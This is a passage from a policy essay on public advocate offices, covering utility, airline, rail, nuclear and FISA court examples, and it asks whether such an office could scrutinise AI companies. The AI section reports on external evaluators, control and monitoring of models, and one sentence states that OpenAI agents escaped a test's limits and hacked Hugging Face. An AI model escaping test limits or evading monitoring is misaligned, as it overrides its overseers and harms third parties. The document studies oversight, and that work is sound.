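Pollution and public safety are harder for the office to include. The usual reply is that the commission must already balance the wider public interest, and that environmental groups and others can argue for what the office leaves out. This works in California, where such groups appear before the commission, but less well in a state where the office is the only party facing the utility.

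Some officials read a consumer mandate more broadly. Writing from the Massachusetts attorney general's office, Tepper and Caiazzo (2022), in *Comment on Rethinking Grid Governance for the Climate Change Era*, distinguished consumer advocates from agencies that serve the general public interest. But they also argued that consumers have an interest in getting the most from clean energy they have already paid for. This is sensible where the money is already spent. If it became a reason to support any new clean energy project, the office would again be balancing consumer interests against other public interests.

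Maine's ranking and New Jersey's rule are compromises, and each has a weakness. Maine's list shows who comes first but not by how much, so the advocate can't use it to decide whether to save a poor household $1 if that costs a small shop $100. Under New Jersey's rule, the office's position may depend on who else has hired a lawyer. Stefanie Brand, who ran that office, summarised its approach as advocating for "the have nots". She also told Katz and Schneider that people had accused her of being a climate change denier.

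An office works best when it can measure its client's interest, and for most utility questions the bill is a good measure. Cutting the return on equity by half a point saves every customer money, which fits Gormley's finding that official advocates do best when consumers agree. The Ohio dispute was nearly as simple once the law defined the client as households. In the solar dispute, the office could estimate the effect on bills, but it had clients on both sides and a promise was at stake. On wildfires, the bill includes the cost of safety but leaves out most of the benefit. A legislature that wants an advocate to argue about safety would need to give the office another measure, such as fires prevented per dollar, and specify how much worse it considers one catastrophe than many small losses.

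## Has the device worked in federal agencies, on safety, or in secret proceedings?

The best evidence on public advocate offices comes from the states, where the offices dispute prices at public hearings. Federal agencies also tried such offices, mostly in the 1970s, with much less success. There is little evidence on safety, where an office usually has no price to dispute, and even less on proceedings closed to the public.

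### The airline passengers' advocate

Federal regulators hired lawyers to represent the public before any state created an office to do so. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads, contracted with such lawyers as early as 1903, according to Stein. One of them was Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice. In 1913 the New York Times discussed whether he would represent shippers, minority shareholders or both. These lawyers worked on single cases, so they could not build up knowledge of an industry the way a permanent office can.

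The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled air fares until Congress deregulated the airlines, came closer to having a permanent office. In November 1974 it turned the passenger complaints section of its enforcement bureau into the Office of the Consumer Advocate and let the office take part in cases. The office could file evidence and propose new rules without asking permission, but it could not appeal, and the Board controlled its staff and budget.

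By 1976 the office had three lawyers, four economic researchers, 15 support staff and $220,000 a year. The airlines together spent more than $3 million on the Board's proceedings that year, nearly 14 times as much. In Ohio, by comparison, the utilities spent about twice the state advocate's budget on their rate cases. The airline advocate won two of the nine fare cases it took part in, including one of the five about fare increases.

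The Board's procedures limited the advocate, as did money. The Board set fares with a formula based on industry averages and the results of a five-year study, so proving that one airline had wasted money would have changed little. The advocate had to challenge the formula, and the Board did not have to give the advocate's views any special weight. The Board also had only 30 days to decide on a fare change, far less than a state rate case takes. One dissent from a Board decision cited the advocate's memo, but the majority could disregard it without facing an appeal from the office.

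The office knew more about passengers' everyday problems, because it still received their complaints about overbooking and damaged baggage. Before it could appear in cases, it sent the Board a paper on baggage handling, but nothing happened until the Senate took up the subject. It then relied more on formal filings, which the Board could not dismiss so easily. Stein doubts that fewer lost bags helped passengers as much as lower fares would have.

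The office's director, Jack Yohe, told senators in 1975 that he balanced passengers' interests with those of airlines and regulators. He may have said this to avoid provoking the industry, but a passengers' advocate is not supposed to balance those interests. Yohe also did not want a separate budget, because he would have had to defend it before congressional committees. The office disappeared along with the Board after Congress passed the deregulation law in 1978. Fares then fell, so Congress probably did more for passengers by ending the Board's control of fares than the advocate could have done by contesting fares one at a time.

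### Two offices for rail users

In 1973 Congress began combining several bankrupt railroads in the Northeast into a single company, Conrail. Many towns could lose their only rail line under the plan, and few could send anyone to Washington to object. A planning office inside the Interstate Commerce Commission created the Office of Public Counsel to help them.

The new office had seven lawyers and four support staff, and it hired outside lawyers to work with the affected towns. These lawyers explained the plan at regional hearings, took people's views back to Washington, and helped local rail users form committees to defend their branch lines. Senator Vance Hartke called the office an "unqualified success".

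To make the arrangement permanent, Congress created the Office of Rail Public Counsel in 1976. On paper, the office had the protections that state advocates want. The president would appoint its director for four years with the Senate's consent, the commission would not control its budget, and the office could challenge the commission in court.

The president was supposed to appoint the director within 60 days, but the Senate did not hold hearings on a nominee, Howard Heffron, until late 1977. The commission asked whether it could appoint somebody in the meantime, and the Justice Department said no, so the office did little before 1978.

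Heffron set three priorities: consulting people who used lightly travelled lines, improving the record in the commission's cases, and drawing attention to the dangers of moving hazardous materials by rail. In 1978 Congress also gave the office a role in energy cases. A House committee report on rail rates for coal found that the office had sought the views of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents electric utilities, and the National Coal Association, but not those of the public. Both associations could afford their own lawyers, but the office was legally required to represent people who might otherwise go unheard.

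Stein concludes that private interests had swayed the office. It had neglected its clients, but it may not have been working against them. Coal-burning utilities wanted cheaper rail freight, and their customers would probably have gained too, since many state commissions let utilities pass fuel costs straight through to bills. The office's lack of results is a stronger criticism. The records Stein examined show that it took part in rate cases but include no victories, and it was involved in only two court cases.

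Congress cut the office's funding from $1.85 million to $1.2 million for 1980 and authorised none after that. The office continued to exist in law until 1995, when Congress abolished both it and the commission.

Some members of Congress had argued from the start that the office duplicated the commission, which already had a duty to the public and a bureau of investigation. They turned to that bureau instead, but the House report found that the commission had restricted the bureau's access to evidence in one case and refused to let it develop the record in another.

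### Did independence hurt the rail counsel?

Stein argues that independence helps state advocates but made federal ones less successful. The argument rests on three offices:

| Office | Separate from the regulator? | Task | Contact with the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline advocate | No | Fares and complaints | Passengers' complaints | Won two of nine fare cases |
| First rail office | No | Comments on one reorganisation | Outreach lawyers and regional hearings | Congress praised it and made it permanent |
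| Second rail office | Yes | Rail users nationwide | Very little | No recorded wins on rates; lost its funding |

An independent federal office depends on the president to choose a director and on Congress to fund it. The people it represents find it hard to organise, so they are unlikely to lobby for it. An office inside an agency avoids both problems. Stein adds that rail users across the country have more varied interests than one state's electricity customers, so a national office can more easily lose touch with them.

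This is plausible, but only one of the three offices was independent, and it differed from the others in other ways too. The first rail office worked on one plan in one region and never had to contest a rate. Its successor had to cover the country, and its initial budget did not allow for outreach lawyers or technical consultants. An office inside the commission might also have failed with that job and budget.

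The second rail office had more than eight times the airline advocate's budget, but less than Ohio spent on its state advocate. Stein replies that federal offices were probably short of money because politicians wanted to get rid of them, and that state offices survive on very different budgets. Political opposition may explain why Congress cut off the rail office's money in 1980, but it does not show that independence weakened the office's arguments. Stein thinks the office probably dropped the outreach programme for lack of funding.

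A 1977 Senate study rated the independent rail office less effective than the airline advocate. But the airline advocate was already operating, while the rail office still had no director and had not really started work.

The rail office's worst problems also had little to do with its separation from the commission. Congress could have funded it through a levy on railroads, as several states do with utilities, and let a deputy run it until the president appointed a head. None of the three offices had that combination, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. The federal record is a good reason to specify an office's funding and leadership in the law that creates it, but a much weaker reason to put the office inside the regulator.

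### The advocate Congress refused to create

While these offices were opening and closing, campaigners wanted a single federal advocate that could argue for consumers before any agency. Senator Estes Kefauver proposed a Department of Consumers in 1961. Later bills would have put the advocate in the White House, the Justice Department or an agency of its own.

One of these bills passed the Senate around 1970 but never reached a vote on the House floor. In the next Congress the House passed a version, but its supporters in the Senate failed three times to end debate on it. The last bill had President Carter's support, but the House voted it down in February 1978. Business groups had lobbied hard against it. According to a history Stein cites, it also failed because some in the press and some consumer campaigners had changed their minds.

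The proposal's breadth probably made it harder to pass. A general advocate gave every regulated industry a reason to object, whereas an airline advocate worried only the airlines. Agencies also had reason to object, since the new body could have challenged any of them. Later proposals have been narrower. For example, a 2009 House climate bill would have created a consumer advocate at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, but it did not become law.

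One federal advocate did survive, at the agency that regulates postal rates. In the 1970s, the Postal Rate Commission had to let one of its officers take part in hearings on behalf of consumers. Its successor, the Postal Regulatory Commission, must still name a representative for the general public in its public proceedings, and it usually picks a staff member. This representative comments on subjects such as postage prices and mail service quality.

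There seems to be no good evidence on how much difference the postal representative makes. Researchers compared states with and without a utility advocate, but there is only one federal postal regulator, and it has had a representative for decades. The role may have lasted because it is cheap and has no separate budget for Congress to cut. It is also not very threatening, because the commission chooses who fills it.

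### Safety advocates

The defeat of the general consumer advocate also left a gap in safety regulation. In 1970 a national commission on product safety recommended a consumer advocate at the new agency it proposed. Stein records that Congress dropped this from the final law because it expected the general advocate to do the job. The Consumer Product Safety Commission therefore opened without its own advocate.

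The clearest federal example of an advocate improving safety comes from the second rail office. Although it had no recorded wins on rates, it told Congress that it had helped bring about a requirement for speed indicators in locomotives hauling hazardous materials. Congress decided the office's funding, so the office had a reason to exaggerate. But an advocate could plausibly succeed with a request like this, because a speed indicator has a known price, an inspector can easily check for one, and anyone can understand why a driver needs it.

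Nuclear reactors are a harder case. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and two inquiries examined how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed plants. Its hearings looked a little like rate cases, with an applicant, the commission's staff and sometimes a volunteer intervenor. But the staff typically held informal talks with the applicant first, and the two might already have agreed that the plant was safe by the time the hearing began. If so, nobody with comparable expertise would argue that it wasn't.

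A commission appointed by the president proposed a partial solution, an Office of Hearing Counsel that would stay out of the informal talks, make sure that hearings dealt with the important safety questions, and be able to appeal. The office would be an objective party, so it was closer to a commission's advocacy staff than to a public advocate who takes one side. Most of the *Commission Recommendations* on safety dealt with engineering and management, such as better control rooms and more attention to the possibility of several failures at once.

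The regulator also commissioned its own inquiry, by Rogovin and Frampton. Their report, *Three Mile Island*, covers licensing before the accident in the first part of its second volume, and it reportedly recommended an office of public counsel. Judging by its name, that office would probably have been closer to the state utility advocates.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has no such office today. It is unclear why the idea went no further, but the timing was bad. The House had just rejected the general consumer advocate, and Congress was about to stop funding the rail counsel. Utilities had also nearly stopped ordering reactors, so a new office would have had few new plants to examine.

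A reactor advocate would have had to work without the quick feedback that a utility advocate gets from bills. Suppose the advocate wanted every reactor to have a $20 million backup pump that would halve the chance of a serious accident, from one in 10,000 a year to one in 20,000. Over 40 years, the pump would prevent an average of 0.002 accidents per reactor. If an accident would do $10 billion of damage, the pump's benefit would be $20 million, the same as its cost. An expert who thought the original risk was twice as high would strongly support the pump, and one who thought it was half as high would oppose it.

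The accident record would do little to settle the disagreement. With 100 reactors running for 40 years, the chance of having no serious accident is about 67 per cent without the pumps and 82 per cent with them. Because no serious accident is the most likely result either way, a legislator could not tell from the record whether the advocate had saved lives or wasted $2 billion.

The regulator could still have to answer the advocate's evidence, as a utility commission does. An expert's analysis of how a pump might fail can go in the record as easily as an expert's estimate of the return on equity. So an advocate can do the same kind of work on safety, but outsiders will find it much harder to judge the results. They would have to look at which hazards the office identified, whether the regulator responded with evidence, and whether inspectors later found the same faults.

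### A court that usually hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has an unusual counterpart to the public advocate. Congress created the court in 1978, after investigators found that the executive branch had spied on people in the United States because of their politics. Its 11 judges decide whether the government may carry out certain kinds of surveillance, and three more judges sit on a court of review. Both courts normally hear only from the government (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

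Utility customers are hard to organise, but they know they have a bill. Most people under secret surveillance do not know about it, so they cannot object. Communications companies can challenge the orders they receive, but they may care more about their own costs and legal risks than about their customers' privacy.

Since 2015 the court has been able to hear from an outside expert called an amicus curiae, or friend of the court. It must keep a list of at least five people eligible to serve. When a case involves a "novel or significant interpretation of the law", it must appoint one of them unless it finds that inappropriate. It may also appoint someone in other cases.

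An amicus needs a security clearance to see classified material, and the court largely decides which documents are relevant. Some reformers wanted amici to have access to everything the judges see, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). Without that access, an amicus may not know an important document exists. A utility advocate who suspects something is missing can send the company another data request.

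Amici also lack most of what makes a public advocate office powerful. They have no permanent office or client, and they can join a case only if the court invites them. They cannot appeal a decision, although the government can if it loses.

Congress would find it difficult to change the rule on appeals. The Constitution generally requires anyone who appeals in a federal court to have suffered a specific injury that the court can put right, which an amicus has not. A 2023 bill would have let amici ask for a higher court to consider a legal question, but the Congressional Research Service thought this could also raise constitutional problems. The rail counsel had a legal right to go to court, so a permanent government office might have a better chance of being allowed to appeal than a private lawyer invited for one case.

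### What the court's advisers have changed

The two courts appointed five people a total of seven times in 2024, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The surveillance court received 352 ordinary applications that year, so even if each appointment had been for a different application, amici would have taken part in only about 2 per cent of them. Many applications concern a single target and may raise no new legal question, which makes the low share less worrying.

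The court also reviews a few much larger requests. Under a law known as Section 702, the government could collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate order for each person. The court instead approved the rules for a whole programme, for up to a year at a time. These programmes had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 the year before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the ODNI, which oversees American intelligence agencies. A good argument about a programme's rules could therefore affect far more people than a win in an ordinary case.

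The court treated the two kinds of request differently in 2024:

| Court's decision | Ordinary applications | Section 702 programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Approved as proposed | 267 | 0 |
| Modified | 69 | 3 |
| Refused in part | 15 | 0 |
| Refused entirely | 0 | 0 |

The court changed all three of the programmes it ruled on, compared with about a fifth of the ordinary applications. A law passed in April 2024 made it normal to appoint an amicus for these programmes, so influential amici could explain the difference. But the figures do not show whether an amicus took part in all three or suggested any of the changes. Judges may also look harder at a programme with hundreds of thousands of targets, even without an amicus.

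Amici might also have an effect without appearing. Utilities file fewer rate cases in states with an advocate, and the government might drop a doubtful request if it knew an expert would examine it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports any case where the court said it was considering an amicus and the government then withdrew or changed its request to avoid the legal question. It reported none for 2024. The government could still have dropped some ideas before telling the court about them, and nobody outside the government would know.

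The best example of an amicus making a difference concerns the vetting of foreigners who want to come to the United States. The 2024 law required that agencies be able to search Section 702 data for this purpose. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, an amicus pointed out that these searches could reveal the identities of Americans, and the court then limited the searches. Like an advocate in a rate case, the amicus raised a problem that the other side had little reason to emphasise.

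It is unclear whether they acted wisely. The blog's author feared that the limits were excessive, and asked whether border officials should be denied an American's name if intelligence files linked that person to a traveller and to drug smuggling. The author also doubted that the public had enough facts to debate the question. In a utility case, both sides could look up the evidence and argue about it.

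### A stronger role with new limits

The 2024 law gave amici more work but also put new restrictions on them. They now need expertise in both civil liberties and intelligence collection, where practicable. In testimony published by the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for surveillance reform, Goitein (2026) argued that the law favours former government staff and limits the issues amici can address. Former intelligence staff may be slower to question methods they once used, and states face a similar problem when they hire utility advocates from the industry.

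The law also requires the court, if it appoints an amicus to examine a surveillance programme, to rule within 60 days of the government's request, except in extraordinary circumstances. An amicus who joined the case three weeks after the request would have less than six weeks to study the programme and make an argument, and the judges would need part of that time to reach a decision.

These rules may soon have little to apply to, because Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026. The court had reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders can continue until they expire. In mid-November Congress had not settled whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). If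 Congress does not act by March 2027, amici will have no new programmes to examine, though the court could still appoint them in other cases that raised new legal questions.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out what the court decided. In April 2026 the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish the March ruling within 15 days. By 22 June it had apparently not done so. In September, Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government was almost two weeks late in declassifying one of the court's opinions. Even the number of surveillance programmes submitted in 2024 was secret until the government declassified it, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*.

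This secrecy matters because an amicus who loses can do very little, whereas a utility advocate can appeal, talk to a journalist or go to the legislature. The travel case suggests that hearing an amicus can still be worthwhile, since judges who hear only from the government may miss something important.

Congress has provided a small substitute for a public hearing. Under the 2024 law, the court must keep transcripts, and party leaders and the heads of the intelligence and judiciary committees can attend its proceedings or send up to two staff each. They can see whether the government answered the amicus's argument, and they can change the law if it did not. But they have many other duties, and voters cannot check whether they attended.

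## Could a public advocate do the work of absent outside critics of AI?

AI companies have plenty of outside critics, but most can't see a company's evidence, and those who can have the company's permission. Regulators seldom have to answer either group. A utility advocate has a right to the evidence and argues before a commission that must address its arguments, so a similar office could do some of what AI's critics can't. But it would need a formal decision-making process to take part in, and members of Congress have only proposed such a process.

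### What outside critics do

Outside critics find facts that a company hasn't published, dispute its published claims, ask questions that nobody inside the company thought of, and warn the public. In the autumn of 2026, a dispute over Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, involved most of this work.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, models could improve faster than people can check them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held some 15 interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice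 as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 times or three times.

This finding bore on the company's public risk report from August, which described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty, giving a central estimate just below double and adding that a higher figure was plausible. METR, which could read both versions, calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

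In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so the public got METR's conclusions without most of the reasons for them. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

That disclosure alerted Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, and he asked Anthropic for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work." Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December. In New Hampshire, the consumer advocate would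 have had the confidential version from the start.

Critics have also questioned whether companies and governments are testing the right thing. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual outside test could not have caught the problem. Evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, but this problem arose much earlier in development.

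### Who does this work, and on whose terms

Journalists, academics and campaign groups also criticise AI companies, mostly using public information. Governments have more resources but may also depend on the companies' cooperation. Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the most capable models before deployment, according to UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister's written answer of 3 December. But in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The same month, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed questions for the companies in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), including whether they should decide for themselves if a model needs independent testing.

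The closest scrutiny comes from evaluators who work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The six-person team has company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

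Earlier terms were weaker for reviewers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it redacted nothing. METR's deeper investigation, under better terms, lost most of its best evidence to redaction. The difference makes sense because evaluators who see more have more confidential information to leave out.

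OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | First phase covers one large training run |
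| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Assessors get "some of the same internal resources" as OpenAI's researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

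Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for an evaluator's right to explain the limits it works under. A utility has no such control over what its witnesses say under cross-examination.

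*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) is the harshest criticism of these arrangements. It argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Despite its closeness to Anthropic, METR disputed the company's account of the warning threshold. But Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back.

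Evaluators also have no power over what companies do with their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published in September before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in decisions. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. That should lead to more checking, but hiring an auditor doesn't commit a company to follow the auditor's recommendations.

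### What could an advocate join?

A utility advocate gets its influence from four features of a rate case. The commission has yet to decide, so the advocate's arguments can still affect the decision. The advocate has a right to evidence, the commission has to answer that evidence, and a court can review the answer on appeal. The airline passengers' advocate could not appeal, and the surveillance court's outside advisers cannot appeal and have no secure right to documents, which limits what either could do with a good argument.

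The European Union already has part of this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model, restrict its sale and fine its maker. But a company doesn't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so an advocate would have no proceeding to join until the Commission opened a case. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a serious risk. In a case, the Commission must hear the company and give reasons for its decision. Outsiders have no matching right to the company's evidence, and most can go to court only if the decision affects them directly and individually. Somebody who fears a future accident would struggle to meet that test.

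In the United States, three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of tests and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe how they differ:

| Proposal | Decision an advocate could join | Who would test the model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | An attempt by the government to block a model | Independent verification organisations |
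| MONITOR Act | Approval of an advanced model, required before its release | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Whether a model meets government standards before release or use inside the company | Government evaluators inside the company |

MONITOR is the closest to a rate case, because the company has to apply and the regulator has to decide. It would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law. That would help an advocate, since an informal approval has no public file and no set point at which an outsider can object. Under FRONTIER, a model might never come up for a decision unless the government tried to block it. SAFE would let an advocate argue earlier, before a company used a model internally, and the regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow.

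A pending decision would not guarantee the other conditions. Federal agencies generally have to explain their decisions, and courts can overturn arbitrary ones, so an AI regulator would probably have to give reasons unless Congress exempted it. A right to evidence is less likely to follow automatically, because an agency normally has to hold a trial-like hearing only if a statute requires it. Without such a hearing, the company and the regulator could privately agree that a model was safe, as reactor owners and the nuclear regulator's staff sometimes did before Three Mile Island.

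Appeals would favour the company. A company that is refused approval can easily show a court that it has been injured, but someone who thinks an approved model is dangerous may have no injury to show until the model does harm. Congress could give an advocate the right to sue, as it did the rail counsel, but it would have to write that right into the law, along with a hearing and access to confidential files.

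None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This is a notable change from the original FRONTIER Act, proposed in July, which was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States would remain free to experiment with an AI advocate, as they did with utility advocates, though a state would first need a regulator with decisions to make.

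### The case for an office

Several current proposals would strengthen the position of outside testers, but testing is a different job from advocacy. A government evaluator under SAFE would measure what a model does, and an advocate would then use the results to look for weaknesses in the company's case and demand an answer from the regulator.

A permanent office could build up knowledge that is lost when short projects end. Transluce has six weeks at OpenAI and Apollo has four months. An advocate who examined one model would still be there to examine the next, and would know what the company had promised before.

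The power to demand documents would matter even more. Anthropic could refuse Byrne's request for the full report, even though he chairs a parliamentary committee. An advocate with subpoena power could get a court to enforce its request, and the company would have to explain to a judge why letting officials read the report in confidence would help its competitors.

An office with a duty to appear would also examine the companies that cooperate least. METR has carried out most of its published assessments in partnership with the developer. It could assess the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without their makers' help because anyone can download them, but it needs a company's cooperation to assess a model kept on that company's own computers. When access is voluntary, secretive developers therefore get less scrutiny than open ones, even though they may need more.

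### The case against it

The most basic objection is that nobody agrees on whom the office would represent. Households want lower electricity bills, but people want different things from AI. Some want a new model as soon as possible for their work or their health, while others fear that it will take their job or help someone attack a hospital's computers. On almost every question, an advocate for all of them would face the problem that rooftop solar posed in California.

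Congress could give the office a clear side by limiting its mandate to people who might suffer serious harm from a model and leaving the regulator to weigh the benefits. But the same person can be at risk from both release and delay. A model that is good at finding security flaws can help an attacker break into a hospital, but it can also help the hospital fix those flaws first. So even under the narrower mandate, the people the office represents might not want it to oppose every release.

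The office would also have no measure like a utility bill. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies don't usually make claims precise enough to check. Even the pace of progress is hard to measure. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on one index of benchmark scores had sped up 1.9 times, but other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The experts in the invented rate case disagreed about whether shareholders should earn 9.3 or 9.8 per cent, whereas the highest estimate of the speed-up is more than two and a half times the lowest. These estimates also measure only the speed of progress, not how dangerous the systems are.

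An advocate might improve this situation a little. If the regulator had to answer the advocate's objections, companies would have a reason to state their safety claims in a form that could withstand them. Legislators could judge the office by which faults it identified and whether later incidents confirmed them. But because disasters are rare, legislators could still learn very little from them about whether the office was doing well.

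A new office would also have to compete with AI companies and nonprofits for the same specialists. METR has six employees at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI, together more than the eight people in the median public advocate office. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, enough to run the median advocate office for 2,500 years. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, has stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

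The office could hire the nonprofits as its experts, much as utility advocates hire economists. This would work better if the law guaranteed the nonprofits access to AI companies. Otherwise, a company might quickly shut out a nonprofit that testified against it.

Political control, already a danger in Georgia and Vermont, could take another form in AI because the few people who understand the technology move between government and the companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, said Matt Clifford had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Clifford had also advised the prime minister on AI. Congress could bar an AI advocate from jobs at AI companies for several years, but that would make it even harder to find one.

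An office holding secrets about unreleased models would also attract thieves. Even METR (2026) had two security incidents in the first half of the year. Attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May someone probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes no sensitive information got out. An advocate could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the company's premises, as the embedded evaluators do, but this would make it somewhat less independent.

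Finally, the office might reassure people without protecting them. Gyges thinks that calling METR a check on Anthropic looks like an attempt to evade oversight, and an official advocate could shield a company from criticism better than a nonprofit does. The risk is greater when the advocate settles, because the company can then announce that even the public's lawyer agreed, much as it could cite an auditor's approval of its safety work. An advocate who loses a case at least leaves a written objection that others can use after an accident.

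### What Gormley's table predicts

Gormley found that volunteers did best on simple issues and official advocates on issues that didn't divide consumers. He was studying utility commissions in the late 1970s, so applying his table to AI is an inference, and the examples here are invented:

| | The public mostly agrees | The public is divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | How soon a company must report that its AI hacked someone. *Both kinds of advocate should be effective.* | How old a child must be to use an AI companion. *Volunteers should be effective.* |
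| **Complex** | Whether a company's monitoring would catch a model that was deceiving it. *Official advocates should be effective.* | Whether to release a powerful model now or wait. *Neither should be effective.* |

Whether to release a powerful model is the decision people care most about, and it is the kind on which Gormley expected both kinds of advocate to fail. The prospects look better for some parts of that decision. Hardly anyone benefits from a monitoring system that doesn't work, so people who want the model immediately and people who want it delayed can both accept an advocate who shows that the company's monitoring has a gap. An AI advocate would therefore probably do better at testing the evidence for a release than at arguing about whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Similarly, in rate cases, the evidence that advocates succeed is stronger for the return on equity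 than for who should pay for the network.

### Choosing a private group instead

A government could try to represent missing views without setting up a permanent office. Rossi and Stack (2023), in *Representative Rulemaking*, examine how federal agencies write general rules. An agency publishes a draft and anyone can comment, but in many cases only the regulated companies do. When public interest groups comment, their submissions are often less sophisticated than the industry's. Rossi and Stack argue that this biases the information an agency relies on, because a company has an incentive to submit the studies that help it and leave out the rest.

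Vanderbilt Law's *How to Make Notice and Comment Rulemaking More Representative* proposes that an agency list at the outset the groups it expects to hear from, and report at the end whether it heard from them. If an important group is likely to be missing, the agency would hold a contest to choose a private organisation to speak for that group. This proxy would get no special treatment, and others could still comment. It might serve for one rule or several.

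An AI regulator could use this when writing safety standards. Suppose the draft standards cover AI agents that can break into computers. The agency might expect comments from developers, cloud companies and security firms but not from small hospitals, and select a patients' group with a technical partner to represent them. It could choose a different group for workers. This handles the client problem better than a single office can, because no group has to represent people who disagree with each other. An agency could also start without waiting for Congress.

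The proposal fits a release decision less well. A proxy with no special treatment would have no right to the company's confidential files, which contain most of what matters about an unreleased model. The agency would also choose its own critic, and a group that hoped to win the next contest would have a reason to soften its criticism. The proxy would have no duty to take part in the decision on the next model.

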